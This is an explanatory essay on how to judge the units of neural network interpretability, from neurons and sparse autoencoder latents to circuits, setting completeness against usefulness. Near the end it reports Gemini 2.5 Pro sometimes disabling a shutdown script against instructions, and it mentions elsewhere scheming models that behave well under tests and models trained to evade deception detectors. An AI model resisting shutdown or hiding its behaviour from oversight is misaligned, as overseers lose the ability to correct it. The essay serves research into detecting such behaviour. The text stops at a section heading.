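# How to judge the units of neural network interpretability: usefulness for investigation and causal completeness

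## What an interpretability unit is

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, often billions of them, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, try to work this out by dividing the network into parts, proposing a role for each part, and testing the proposal by experiment. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the most ambitious form of this aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

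A unit is any part produced by such a division. It may be as small as a single number inside the model or as large as a group of many connected components. Networks do not come with their units marked, and researchers disagree about which ones to use and, more fundamentally, about what would make one choice better than another. Some want units that capture everything with a causal influence on the behaviour being studied. Others want units that help them discover or change something about the model, and still others think the right unit depends on the task.

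### How a transformer turns text into activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main components. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, so the vector at the word "it" can include information about the noun "it" refers to. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. One simple nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero.

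Both components add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. At any depth, then, the vector is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out, leaving aside some rescaling steps, as

h = h₀ + Σₖ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ)

where h₀ is the vector for the original token and the sum runs over the layers so far. Because the contributions simply add up, a researcher can pull them apart again and ask what each component put in. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. All the intermediate numbers are activations. They differ from input to input, while the weights stay the same once training ends.

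### The candidate units

| Unit | What it is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One entry of an activation vector, usually in the hidden layer of an MLP | The architecture |
| Attention head | One of the parallel modules that move information between positions | The architecture |
| Direction | A vector in activation space, equivalent to a weighted combination of neurons | Researchers estimate it from activations |
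| Subspace | A plane, or its higher-dimensional counterpart, that several directions span | Researchers estimate it from activations |
| SAE latent | One entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries | Training the second network |
| Transcoder latent | One entry in the dictionary of a transcoder, a sparse second network that imitates what a layer computes | Training the second network |
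| Circuit | A subset of units and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour | Researchers select it |

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) treats all such units as candidate mediators, meaning intermediate steps through which an input causes an output. It distinguishes units that are native to the model from units produced by a separately trained module. Neurons and heads are certainly part of the model, but an SAE latent belongs to a second network, and each latent may or may not match something the model uses.

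A native unit can still be arbitrary. In the hidden layer of an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes different from every other direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The residual stream has no privileged basis. If you rotate all its vectors and undo the rotation in the weights that come next, the model gives the same outputs from different coordinates, so there is little point in asking what any single coordinate means.

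Circuits are units made of other units. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) established much of the current vocabulary in *Zoom In*, a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. In one of their circuits, a car-detecting neuron draws on features from earlier layers, with weights that favour windows at the top of its image patch and wheels at the bottom. Barez and colleagues describe two ways researchers have since applied the idea to language models. Some look for the smallest set of attention heads and MLPs that reproduces a capability across a dataset. Others trace how latents combine to produce the answer to a single prompt.

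The word "feature" is used inconsistently throughout this literature. Papers on SAEs often apply it to the latents. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply it to any subspace of the activations, interpretable or not. Bereska and Gavves reserve it for whatever cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively settled on properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It is safest to distinguish the feature, a property of the input that a model represents internally (such as a text being in French), from the direction or latent that a researcher proposes as its internal counterpart, because calling both "features" assumes that they match.

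### Why the neuron is often the wrong unit

In vision models, the neuron is sometimes a very good unit. Olah and colleagues gave seven separate arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. For one of them, they built a version of the circuit by setting its weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original. But the same network contains a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. No hidden common property explains this. When the researchers generated images to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts appeared separately.

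A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. This observation predates the circuits work. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* traces it to studies of vision models from 2013 onwards, including one in which Szegedy and colleagues found individual neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can consider separately.

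They also found the reverse pattern in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car property thinly over neurons that mostly detect dogs. This is a distributed representation, in which many neurons jointly represent one property while each helps represent many others.

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe to show that the term "distributed representation" covers different arrangements. Suppose a layer must represent objects of four colours and four shapes, using neurons that are either on or off. It could use sixteen neurons, one for each combination. It could use eight, four for colours and four for shapes, and turn on two at a time. Or it could number the sixteen combinations and write the number in binary with four neurons, which is compact, but a weighted sum of those neurons will not in general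 pick out "red". In a fourth scheme, neurons A and B together mean green, D and E together mean square, and A also helps to encode other colours. Neuron A is therefore hard to interpret alone, but the combination A+B, which is a direction, clearly means green.

A layer can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose two neurons store one feature each, and the representation is then rotated by 45 degrees. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that both neurons now respond to both features, yet the features still don't overlap and no information is lost. The neurons are polysemantic only because the feature directions no longer line up with the neuron axes.

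### Linear representation and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis generalises the A+B case. It holds that each feature has its own direction, and that an activation is approximately the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by that feature's strength. Elhage and colleagues give a mechanical reason to expect this. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature in one step only if the feature lies along a direction. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which linear features best represent every concept, from a weak version, in which they represent only some. Linear probes (simple classifiers that researchers train on activations) and steering provide good support for the weak version. The strong version has known counterexamples, including features spread across several interacting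 subspaces, and Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a law.

If all the directions had to be orthogonal, a layer of 1,000 dimensions could represent at most 1,000 features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. High-dimensional spaces have room for many such features because the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The drawback is interference between features, which occurs even in two dimensions.

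Take a layer with two neurons and three features to store. Give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two of them:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction gives a readout of that feature's strength. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the activation is w₁ and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The negative readouts are interference, and a ReLU sets them to zero, leaving 1, 0 and 0, which are exactly the true strengths. Shi and colleagues use the same arrangement and note that the readout stays exact for a single feature at any strength.

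If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation is the sum of their vectors, (0.5, 0.87), and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The right two features are active, but each has half its true strength because the other adds −0.5 to its readout. If all three features are present at strength 1, their vectors cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for an input with no features, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

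In the two-feature case, a decoder built on the assumption that at most two features occur together could recover both at full strength, because only one such combination adds up to (0.5, 0.87). So a layer can store information that a particular readout doesn't recover. Shi and colleagues show this with a smaller code, in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension. As the features become rare, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all the variance of both, while the best linear readout never recovers more than half. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

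Sparsity makes this interference tolerable by keeping it low on average. A feature is sparse if it is absent from most inputs, as nearly every specific topic, name or grammatical construction is absent from most sentences. Suppose each of the three features appears independently on 1% of inputs. Then, of the inputs that contain any of them, only about one in a hundred contains two or more, and the arrangement is exact on the rest. If each appeared on half of all inputs, that share would rise to four in seven, and the third feature would hardly be worth the interference.

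Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements by itself. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the networks represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally sparse features, the best arrangement is the triangle in the example. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses this toy model to distinguish a partial phase, in which directions overlap but some features are missing, from a phase in which the layer represents every feature.

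It is less certain how far any of this describes a large language model. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks, and in late 2026 Barez and colleagues still classed superposition in language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, and the methods researchers use to extract features return interpretable results even where there is no superposition.

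### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

In a toy model the experimenter knows the feature directions. In a trained language model nobody does, and the sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find them by assuming the picture above and fitting it to data. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model of the time. The method has an encoder and a decoder. From an activation x, the encoder computes a strength for every latent i:

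fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The decoder gives each latent a direction dᵢ and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of those directions:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts the vectors eᵢ and dᵢ and the constants cᵢ and b so as to minimise, on average over a large collection of activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises activity among the latents, so that most of them stay at zero on any given input, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. The penalty uses the latents' strengths rather than the number of active latents because that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, which would not make anything sparser. The largest SAE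 that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

This loss does not depend on what later layers do with x. Two reconstruction errors of the same length receive the same penalty, even if one would reverse the model's answer and the other would not affect it. Training also rewards a latent for capturing a common pattern in the activations, even if no later layer uses that pattern. Templeton and colleagues called the loss a proxy for what they cared about, interpretable features that explain behaviour, and said they lacked rigorous ways to check whether their latents captured the model's computation. Training again from a different random seed also gives a partly different dictionary.

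A transcoder is trained with the same kind of sparsity penalty as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing activations. Its latents therefore describe something the layer does, whereas an SAE's latents describe only what the activations contain at one point. For this reason, Barez and colleagues recommend transcoders for MLPs and consider SAEs often sufficient for the residual stream. However, a transcoder only imitates the layer and can compute the right output in a different way. Its loss also measures error only at that layer's output, so, like an SAE's loss, it doesn't account for which errors matter in later layers.

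### Interventions

Researchers can look at activations to see whether a unit correlates with a behaviour. To learn whether the unit contributes to the behaviour, they change the unit and compare some measure of the output, such as the probability of a certain word, before and after. Mueller and colleagues call the difference the unit's indirect effect.

Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its value to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. If the behaviour disappears, the unit contributed to it. Activation patching replaces a unit's value with its value on a chosen second input. For example, one might run a model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and insert a single internal value from the matching sentence about the Colosseum. If the model now answers "Rome", that value carried information about which landmark the sentence was about.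 Researchers with a hypothesis about the whole algorithm can match such swaps to its variables, which they call interchange interventions. Steering adds a direction to the activations or subtracts it to push the behaviour one way. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with single latents, and the resulting changes fitted their interpretations of those latents.

Mueller and colleagues warn that which components appear influential depends on whether an ablation replaces their values with zeros, averages or values from other inputs. A finding that an ablation had no effect therefore means little unless we know which replacement was used.

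A successful intervention also does not settle what a unit is. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, when a model declines to answer a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, this shows only that refusal can be decoded there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then they have an effect under the test conditions. This still does not show that the researchers have found the refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work against a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusal).

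### Two standards for a good unit

In 2020 Olah and colleagues complained that people in the field tended to ask whether a method was useful rather than whether it taught them true statements about the network. Two standards, causal completeness and investigative value, have grown out of a similar contrast. Each covers several demands.

Causal completeness requires a set of units to include everything that bears on the behaviour. People who use the term may mean that nothing outside the units affects the behaviour, that the units are the variables the model uses, or that the account holds on all relevant inputs. The example of three features in two dimensions shows how much these meanings differ.

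The two neurons of that layer fully satisfy the demand about outside influences, because later layers receive only their two values. But the neurons are not the model's own variables. If the next layer reads along the three directions, its variables are three feature strengths, and the first neuron responds to all three. The directions match those variables better, but their accuracy depends on the input. The claim that each readout gives the strength of its feature is exact when one feature is present, off by half when two are, and useless when all three are. A researcher whose test inputs never combined features would not notice the error.

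Completeness alone is also too easy to achieve. Mueller and colleagues observe that one could take a network's entire computation graph as a single unit, which would leave nothing out and hold on every input but explain nothing. They therefore judge units on four criteria together: sparsity (using as little of the network as possible), selectivity (explaining the behaviour in question and little else), generality (covering a wide range of data) and faithfulness (staying true to the original model). Generality corresponds fairly well to the requirement that a unit hold across inputs, and faithfulness to the requirement about influences from outside the unit. Researchers usually test faithfulness by running a proposed circuit in place of the full model. Neither criterion establishes whether the model itself uses these units. Shi and colleagues keep that question separate in their scale of claims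 about features, because replacing activations with a reconstruction may preserve everything the model does downstream without reproducing how the model does it. At the top of their scale, an account must predict the results of internal changes that it was not fitted to.

A unit is good by the standard of investigative value if it helps researchers learn or do something, and it can help in three ways. It can help them find things by suggesting a hypothesis that nobody had. This is the usual argument for SAEs, which Mueller and colleagues value because they can reveal concepts in a model without anyone having to guess them beforehand. A unit can also help researchers predict, if its value indicates what the model will do on inputs that nobody has examined yet. Finally, it can help them change the model through steering or editing. Mueller and colleagues remark that whether a human can understand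 the unit matters much less for this purpose.

A unit that succeeds at one of these may fail at the others. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a probe detects a property with high accuracy, but steering along the same direction does not reliably change the behaviour. Conversely, a single direction in the residual stream can increase or decrease refusal, but Barez and colleagues caution that it may not be the only or complete way the model represents refusal. A unit's value also depends on the alternatives. A latent that detects deception is of little use to an investigator whose linear probe detects it better, and Barez and colleagues advise comparing SAEs with such baselines wherever safety depends on the result.

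Usefulness and causal completeness are different standards, but they are not independent. A direction that controls refusal may be useful even if it leaves out most of the mechanism behind refusal, while the whole computation graph is complete but does not help researchers investigate the model. Joshi and colleagues discuss pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers work towards measurable proxies instead of full explanations. They do not reject this approach, but they ask when success on a proxy will carry over to conditions the proxy did not include, and they think only explicit causal assumptions can answer that. A tool used in deployment must work on the inputs it meets there, which is a weaker version of the requirement that an explanation hold on all relevant inputs. Advocates of the two standards disagree about how much of the mechanism a unit must capture to meet this weaker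 requirement.

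## The case for units that capture the model's whole computation

The case for causally complete units begins with a comparison to software. Companies usually distribute programs in compiled form, as machine instructions without the programmers' variable names and comments. Reverse engineers work out from those instructions what the program does. Olah argues in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that interpretability researchers have nearly the same job. A network's weights correspond to the compiled program, its architecture to the processor that runs it, its activations to the contents of the computer's memory, and its units to variables.

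### Units as variables

Readers learn very little from a line of code such as y = x + 5 until they know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects another, so researchers can't interpret it until they know what both activations represent.

Computer memory doesn't mark where one variable ends and the next begins. Suppose a program stores a person's age in one byte and their height in the next. Someone who reads eight bits starting from the middle of the first byte gets a number made from half of each, which will seem to respond to two unrelated things, as a polysemantic neuron does. Olah therefore thinks finding interpretable units is arguably the field's central task. He thinks understanding a network requires finding its variables and that finding modules only makes this understanding easier, though other researchers put more weight on modules.

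Recording what a model does on many inputs can't replace this work, because there are too many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Limiting the study to realistic inputs still leaves too many. Olah once favoured that approach, but notes that any object could enter a natural photograph from any side, so even realistic images vary in a huge number of ways. Code avoids this problem because it is a finite description that covers every input. So are a network's weights, if anyone can learn to read them. This is a good reason to want complete units, since whatever an account leaves out may matter on inputs that nobody tried.

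Olah also wants what counts as a variable to depend on the network rather than on the researcher. Defining a feature as a property that people can put into words would exclude any feature that humans don't understand. If any function of the input qualifies, a "car and cat" detector is as much a feature as a car detector, although it is probably an arbitrary mixture. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, but admits that this definition is fuzzy.

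The comparison with compiled programs has a weak point, which is that it assumes training produces something like variables even though nobody chose any for the network. In a compiled program, a programmer chose the variables before the code was compiled. Hardware also makes tidy memory layouts efficient, which helps the reverse engineer. Olah thinks activation functions such as ReLU similarly push networks towards features that line up with neurons, but polysemantic neurons show that this push often isn't enough.

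### Debugging and future models

More recently, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the same goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The field calls this goal ambitious mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand fully how neural networks work. Gao's defence came just after Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was changing direction, partly because it was disappointed with progress. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has compared a similar goal to a precise MRI scan for AI models.

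Gao first argues that understanding a model can let researchers distinguish between hypotheses that its outward behaviour cannot settle. For example, a scheming model, which pursues its own aims while behaving well to avoid correction, could give the same answers as a cooperative one in every test that developers run. Gao compares such testing to debugging a program with print statements, which display values as the program runs. Each run yields only a little information, and the resulting picture may be misleading. A proper debugger lets the programmer pause the program and inspect its variables, and people who switch to one often discover several wrong assumptions they hadn't noticed making.

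A print statement shows a value inside the program, but only one the programmer thought to print. So the comparison also counts against using a few probes or latents in isolation, since they too show researchers only part of the model's computation. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, gives a related reason for starting from small parts of a network without a prior theory. It calls this a strange decision but justifies it by the experience that people are easily misled by neural networks.

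The second argument is that methods that work today may stop working on future systems, because Gao expects artificial general intelligence to look very different from current models. Someone who fixes software by changing vaguely relevant settings until it runs can't predict when it will break again. Developers who know why an alignment method works can better judge which changes would break it, or at least get some warning. Gao adds that many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

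There is some evidence that knowledge of mechanisms carries over from one architecture to another. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, which are an alternative to the transformer. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. But they are one mechanism among many, and researchers found them without a complete account of any model. The case is better evidence for Gao's claim that understanding transfers than for the claim that understanding has to be complete.

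### Measuring progress

Gao concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but thinks researchers can still measure progress toward it. To test an explanation of when a unit activates, researchers use only that explanation to predict the unit's activations, then replace the real values with the predictions. If the explanation is good, the model should perform about as well as before. To test an explanation of a circuit, they can use causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter; if performance drops, the explanation has missed something.

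The strictest metrics that Gao and others can think of give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques". Researchers therefore use weaker metrics and make progress by succeeding on gradually stricter ones. Gao wants the field to reward rigour more, because a team that adopts a stricter test may work harder for a result that looks no more impressive than the last one. Gao cites, as an example of progress, sparse circuits that are far smaller than those of 2022, though the researchers found them in models that they had trained to be interpretable.

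Gao takes the zeros as a sign of plenty of room for improvement, and points out that AI capabilities advanced very quickly without a good definition of general intelligence. That is fair, but a test on which every technique scores zero can't show which techniques are closer to passing. For now, all the evidence of progress comes from the weaker tests, and a method could keep improving on those without ever passing a strict one.

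The alternative is to judge methods by their results on practical tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later critique, argues that methods that use a model's internals then have to compete with simpler methods that don't, and that research survives by beating those simpler methods, whether or not it teaches anyone how the model works.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

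Gao's tests check units that researchers already have. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), by Lucius Bushnaq and Bilal Chughtai, examines how researchers find units in the first place. Bushnaq and Chughtai argue that any method that decomposes each layer's activations in isolation, as an ordinary SAE does, will probably find features of the activations instead of features of the model.

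Features of the activations describe statistical patterns in the values at a layer. You could look for them by finding the decomposition that lets you record those values in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the variables around which its computations are organised. You could look for these by drawing a graph with a node for each feature and an edge wherever one feature helps to compute another, and finding the decomposition that makes the graph of the whole model as simple as possible. The two searches can give different answers, and Bushnaq and Chughtai describe four ways this can happen.

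Activations contain patterns that the model never uses. For example, a model might take two numbers, x and y, and treat them as independent, even though every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. The activations will carry a version of that curve, and a method that looks for structure in them may well find it, although no computation in the model depends on it. Real data contain far more regularities than a finite model can learn to use. Bushnaq and Chughtai note that the latents an SAE finds depend heavily on the data used to train it.

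A dictionary can also divide up a pattern differently than the model does. Suppose the activations lie along a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE might cover the curve with 500 latents, each for one short segment, while later layers use only 100 directions. Those directions divide most of the curve more coarsely than the SAE does, but they are finer in a few places that matter for the computation. Those places can't be identified from the activations alone. Bushnaq and Chughtai report that SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model, do learn latents that cover a curve in this way, where the curve encodes each token's position in the text.

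The third problem is that an SAE can learn combinations of features that the model uses separately. Take a layer that represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, where later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn red, blue, square and circle, or it could learn one latent for each combination. Suppose each colour and shape has its own direction of length 1, all orthogonal, and a red square is the sum of two of them. Both dictionaries can then rebuild every activation exactly, but their sparsity penalties differ. With separate latents, two are active at strength 1, so the penalty is proportional to 2. With combined latents, only one is active, at strength √2, so the penalty is proportional to about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined latents, although the model uses colour and shape separately. Bushnaq and Chughtai accept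 that in other arrangements the separate latents are the sparser choice. Even then, sparsity would not show that the model uses them, because a model need not use the sparsest code available.

The last problem arises because a network often needs several neurons to compute one thing. Suppose an MLP with ten hidden neurons approximates x². Each neuron applies a ReLU to a multiple of x plus a constant, which gives a line with one bend. A weighted sum of ten such lines can follow the parabola quite well. The next layer receives only this sum, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional hidden layer matters, and nothing about the activations makes that direction stand out.

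Here a researcher could find that direction by looking at the output weights, but this is much harder in a large layer. Bushnaq and Chughtai imagine 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons to each function, so that a neuron takes part in twenty functions on average. An SAE would return many directions that relate loosely to one task or another. These directions would look interpretable, judged by the inputs that activate them most, but their interactions with the next layer would be very complicated.

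If steering with a latent changes the output, the model presumably uses that latent. When this test was suggested to Bushnaq and Chughtai, one of them replied that it gives some evidence, but that it would be hard to distinguish the model's own feature from a nearby direction with it. Both would rather use more information about the computation from the start, by decomposing either several layers together or the weights directly. They doubt that any public method handles all their examples. Transcoders use more of this information than SAEs, but if an MLP only rotates a curve, a transcoder will still cut the curve into segments that have no role in the model's computation.

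All four cases are thought experiments, though the GPT-2 latents and the dependence on training data partly support them. The cases show that a method can go wrong without any visible sign, but not how often this happens. The paper acknowledges this and gives it as the reason its title includes "may be doomed".

### Whether readable units are enough

A critic in the comments accepted much of this but disputed its importance. The critic argued that finding out that a model represents red and square is useful, even if the SAE has a single latent for "red square". On this view, a model doesn't use human concepts, and the researcher's job is to translate. The critic argued that the translation need not lose anything, because "red square" and "red circle" together cover every red object. Adding their effects on later layers therefore gives the effect of red.

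The authors answered that the same defence would justify using raw neurons. Neurons represent the activations exactly, while SAEs always leave some error. Every linear feature is a combination of neurons, so a researcher could in principle recover the model's variables from neurons by studying what later layers do. But the authors think the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out those variables from the later computation. If a researcher still has to do that afterwards, they argue, decomposing the activations wasn't enough.

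The critic replied that knowing which concepts a model represents, but not exactly how it arranges them, is very different from not knowing the concepts at all. Researchers who use neurons as their units are in the second position. The critic's worry about SAEs was that they don't capture all of a model's concepts in readable form.

Exactness isn't enough, but this doesn't make neurons and latents equally good, because a researcher can learn something from a readable latent that they can't learn from a neuron. The disagreement is about what the units are for. Someone who wants to know whether a model represents a concept can tolerate units that divide the computation wrongly, while someone who wants to trace the computation will have to add up the pieces every time.

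### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Bushnaq has a further example in which no choice of dictionary gives the right division. It appears in *The features a model thinks in do not need to form a basis*, which separates three assumptions that interpretability researchers often run together. Write a for the activation, vᵢ for the direction of feature i, and sᵢ for its strength. The assumptions are:

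1. Each feature is a single number, sᵢ.
2. A linear readout recovers it approximately: sᵢ ≈ vᵢ · a.
3. The activation is the sum of all the features in the layer: a = Σᵢ sᵢvᵢ.

Many people, Bushnaq thinks, treat the third as a consequence of the other two. The example satisfies those two and breaks the third.

A language model could store a thousand animal features, such as elephant and parrot, in a fifty-dimensional subspace. Fifty directions for attributes, such as size and furriness, could span the same subspace, so each animal would also be a combination of attributes. Some circuits would read the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others would read the attribute directions, perhaps to infer that a furry animal in the room could be a problem for someone with allergies. The size direction might even serve circuits that deal with houses or economies.

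Suppose an input mentions only an elephant, so the activation is the elephant direction, with length 1. If its fifty attribute values are similar in magnitude, each has a magnitude of about 1/√50, or 0.14. With attributes as units, a circuit that looks up facts about elephants needs fifty connections, each supplying about 2% of the signal. With animals as units, that circuit needs only one connection, but a circuit that reads size needs up to a thousand, one for each animal. Either choice of units therefore makes one of the two kinds of circuit hard to read.

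Using both sets together doesn't help, because the animals already add up to the whole activation and so do the attributes. Including all 1,050 features at their true strengths therefore gives 2a. One repair, discussed in Bushnaq's replies to readers, is to halve every strength. This restores the right total, but the elephant unit now has strength 0.5, although the model's circuits read a value of 1. In what Bushnaq calls "the worst of both worlds", the circuit for elephant facts gets half of its signal from the elephant unit and the other half in fifty pieces of about 1% each.

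Several readers doubted that such a model would have animal features. One, who posts as chanind, argued that the attributes are the true base units, that an elephant is only a set of attributes that tend to occur together, and that the model cannot represent an elephant without those attributes. Bushnaq accepted the last point but replied that neurons are base units in the same sense, and nobody can follow the computation by looking at neurons. In Bushnaq's view, the elephant direction is special because some circuits read it.

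Adam Newgas put the doubt differently. Suppose developers train the model further on the Scrabble score of each animal's name. New circuits might then identify elephants by a list of attributes that includes a high Scrabble score, while old circuits still use the shorter list. A tool that labelled both lists "elephant" would hide the difference. Bushnaq agreed that a tool shouldn't merge them, but thought the same drift could occur in a model with a separate direction for each animal. Bushnaq also expected much the same trouble if the animals weren't made up only of attributes, for example if they had a hundred dimensions, fifty for attributes and fifty random, but hadn't checked that case carefully.

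Bushnaq suspects that such cases are common, because language models seem to contain many circuits and there is little reason to expect them to share one set of units. If this is right, one dictionary per layer can't give a complete account. Researchers would first have to find the circuits, perhaps by decomposing the weights, and then determine which directions each circuit reads and writes.

### Whether anyone could understand a whole model

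All these arguments depend on people being able to understand a model completely. A commenter under Gao's post doubted that they could, and considered three versions of the goal. In the first, a person understands the model well enough to answer any question about it. The commenter thought this impossible because the world is very detailed, models inherit much of that detail, and no human mind can hold it all.

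A more modest version gives the person plenty of time and lets them study only the parts relevant to each question. But to be certain of an answer, they would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which would again require them to consider all the detail. The last version gives up certainty and requires only arguments that are much more reliable than those pragmatic methods offer. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this version, but networks show self-repair, where later components compensate for one that researchers have removed. They also contain negative heads, which are attention heads that push against the answer the rest of the model supports. Both make it hard to tell from a few experiments what a component contributes. The commenter also questioned whether a goal reduced this far should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic.

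Olah's comparison with software addresses the worry about size better than the worry about hidden structure. A compiled operating system is also too large for anyone to hold in mind, yet reverse engineers often come to understand such programs eventually. However, programmers build large systems with boundaries, so an engineer can usually study one part without reading the others. In a transformer, every component adds its output to the same residual stream, where any later component can read it. If transformers have such boundaries, researchers would have to identify them in each model.

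Gao accepts in the post that full understanding "might not even be possible", but defends the attempt as a bet with a very large potential benefit. Another commenter argued that ambitious work could go further than pragmatic methods, which tend to find a signal, such as a measure of deception, and then optimise the model against it. This can train the model to hide whatever the signal detects, which limits how much developers can use the signal. If ambitious work succeeded, developers could find and correct the cause of the problem, and the resulting signals might also be harder to evade.

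This second commenter also thought the work could succeed in time, because several research programmes look reasonably promising and AI systems may come to do much of the labour. The commenter called a line of research promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, even if its results now look very limited. The sceptic also wanted most of the research to continue as part of a wider portfolio, because it might give researchers new tools and seemed more likely than other work to apply to very different future systems. But the sceptic disliked holding up something probably impossible as the goal.

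## The case for judging units by what they help researchers find

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to work towards near-complete reverse engineering of neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says that this goal still feels far out of reach and that researchers can do useful safety work without achieving it. The team argues that researchers do need an outside check on whether they are making progress, because people who study neural networks easily fool themselves.

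### A goal, a proxy task and the simplest method

The team wants each project to serve a goal that would help artificial general intelligence go well, such as stopping models from acting differently during tests. Researchers can rarely pursue such a goal directly because it concerns future models, so they choose a proxy task that they can measure on a current model. For this goal, they could take a model that behaves better whenever it classifies its input as a likely test, and try to stop it from making that classification. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they had moved closer to the goal.

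Researchers should then try the easiest methods first, such as rewording the prompt, reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers, probing and steering. A more complicated method is worth developing only after these have failed, and worth keeping only if it beats them on the task. By this rule, a dictionary with millions of latents has to do better than a direction that takes minutes to compute. The dictionary did not do better when Anthropic researchers tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising safety tests. Nanda points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the difference between the activations on a single pair of prompts worked instead.

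Sometimes the simplest method uses no internal unit at all. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, and a message warned it that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about two conflicting instructions rather than self-preservation. When the researchers added that the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation there. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even with that clarification, so the explanation may not cover other models.

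### Why a lower reconstruction error stopped counting as progress

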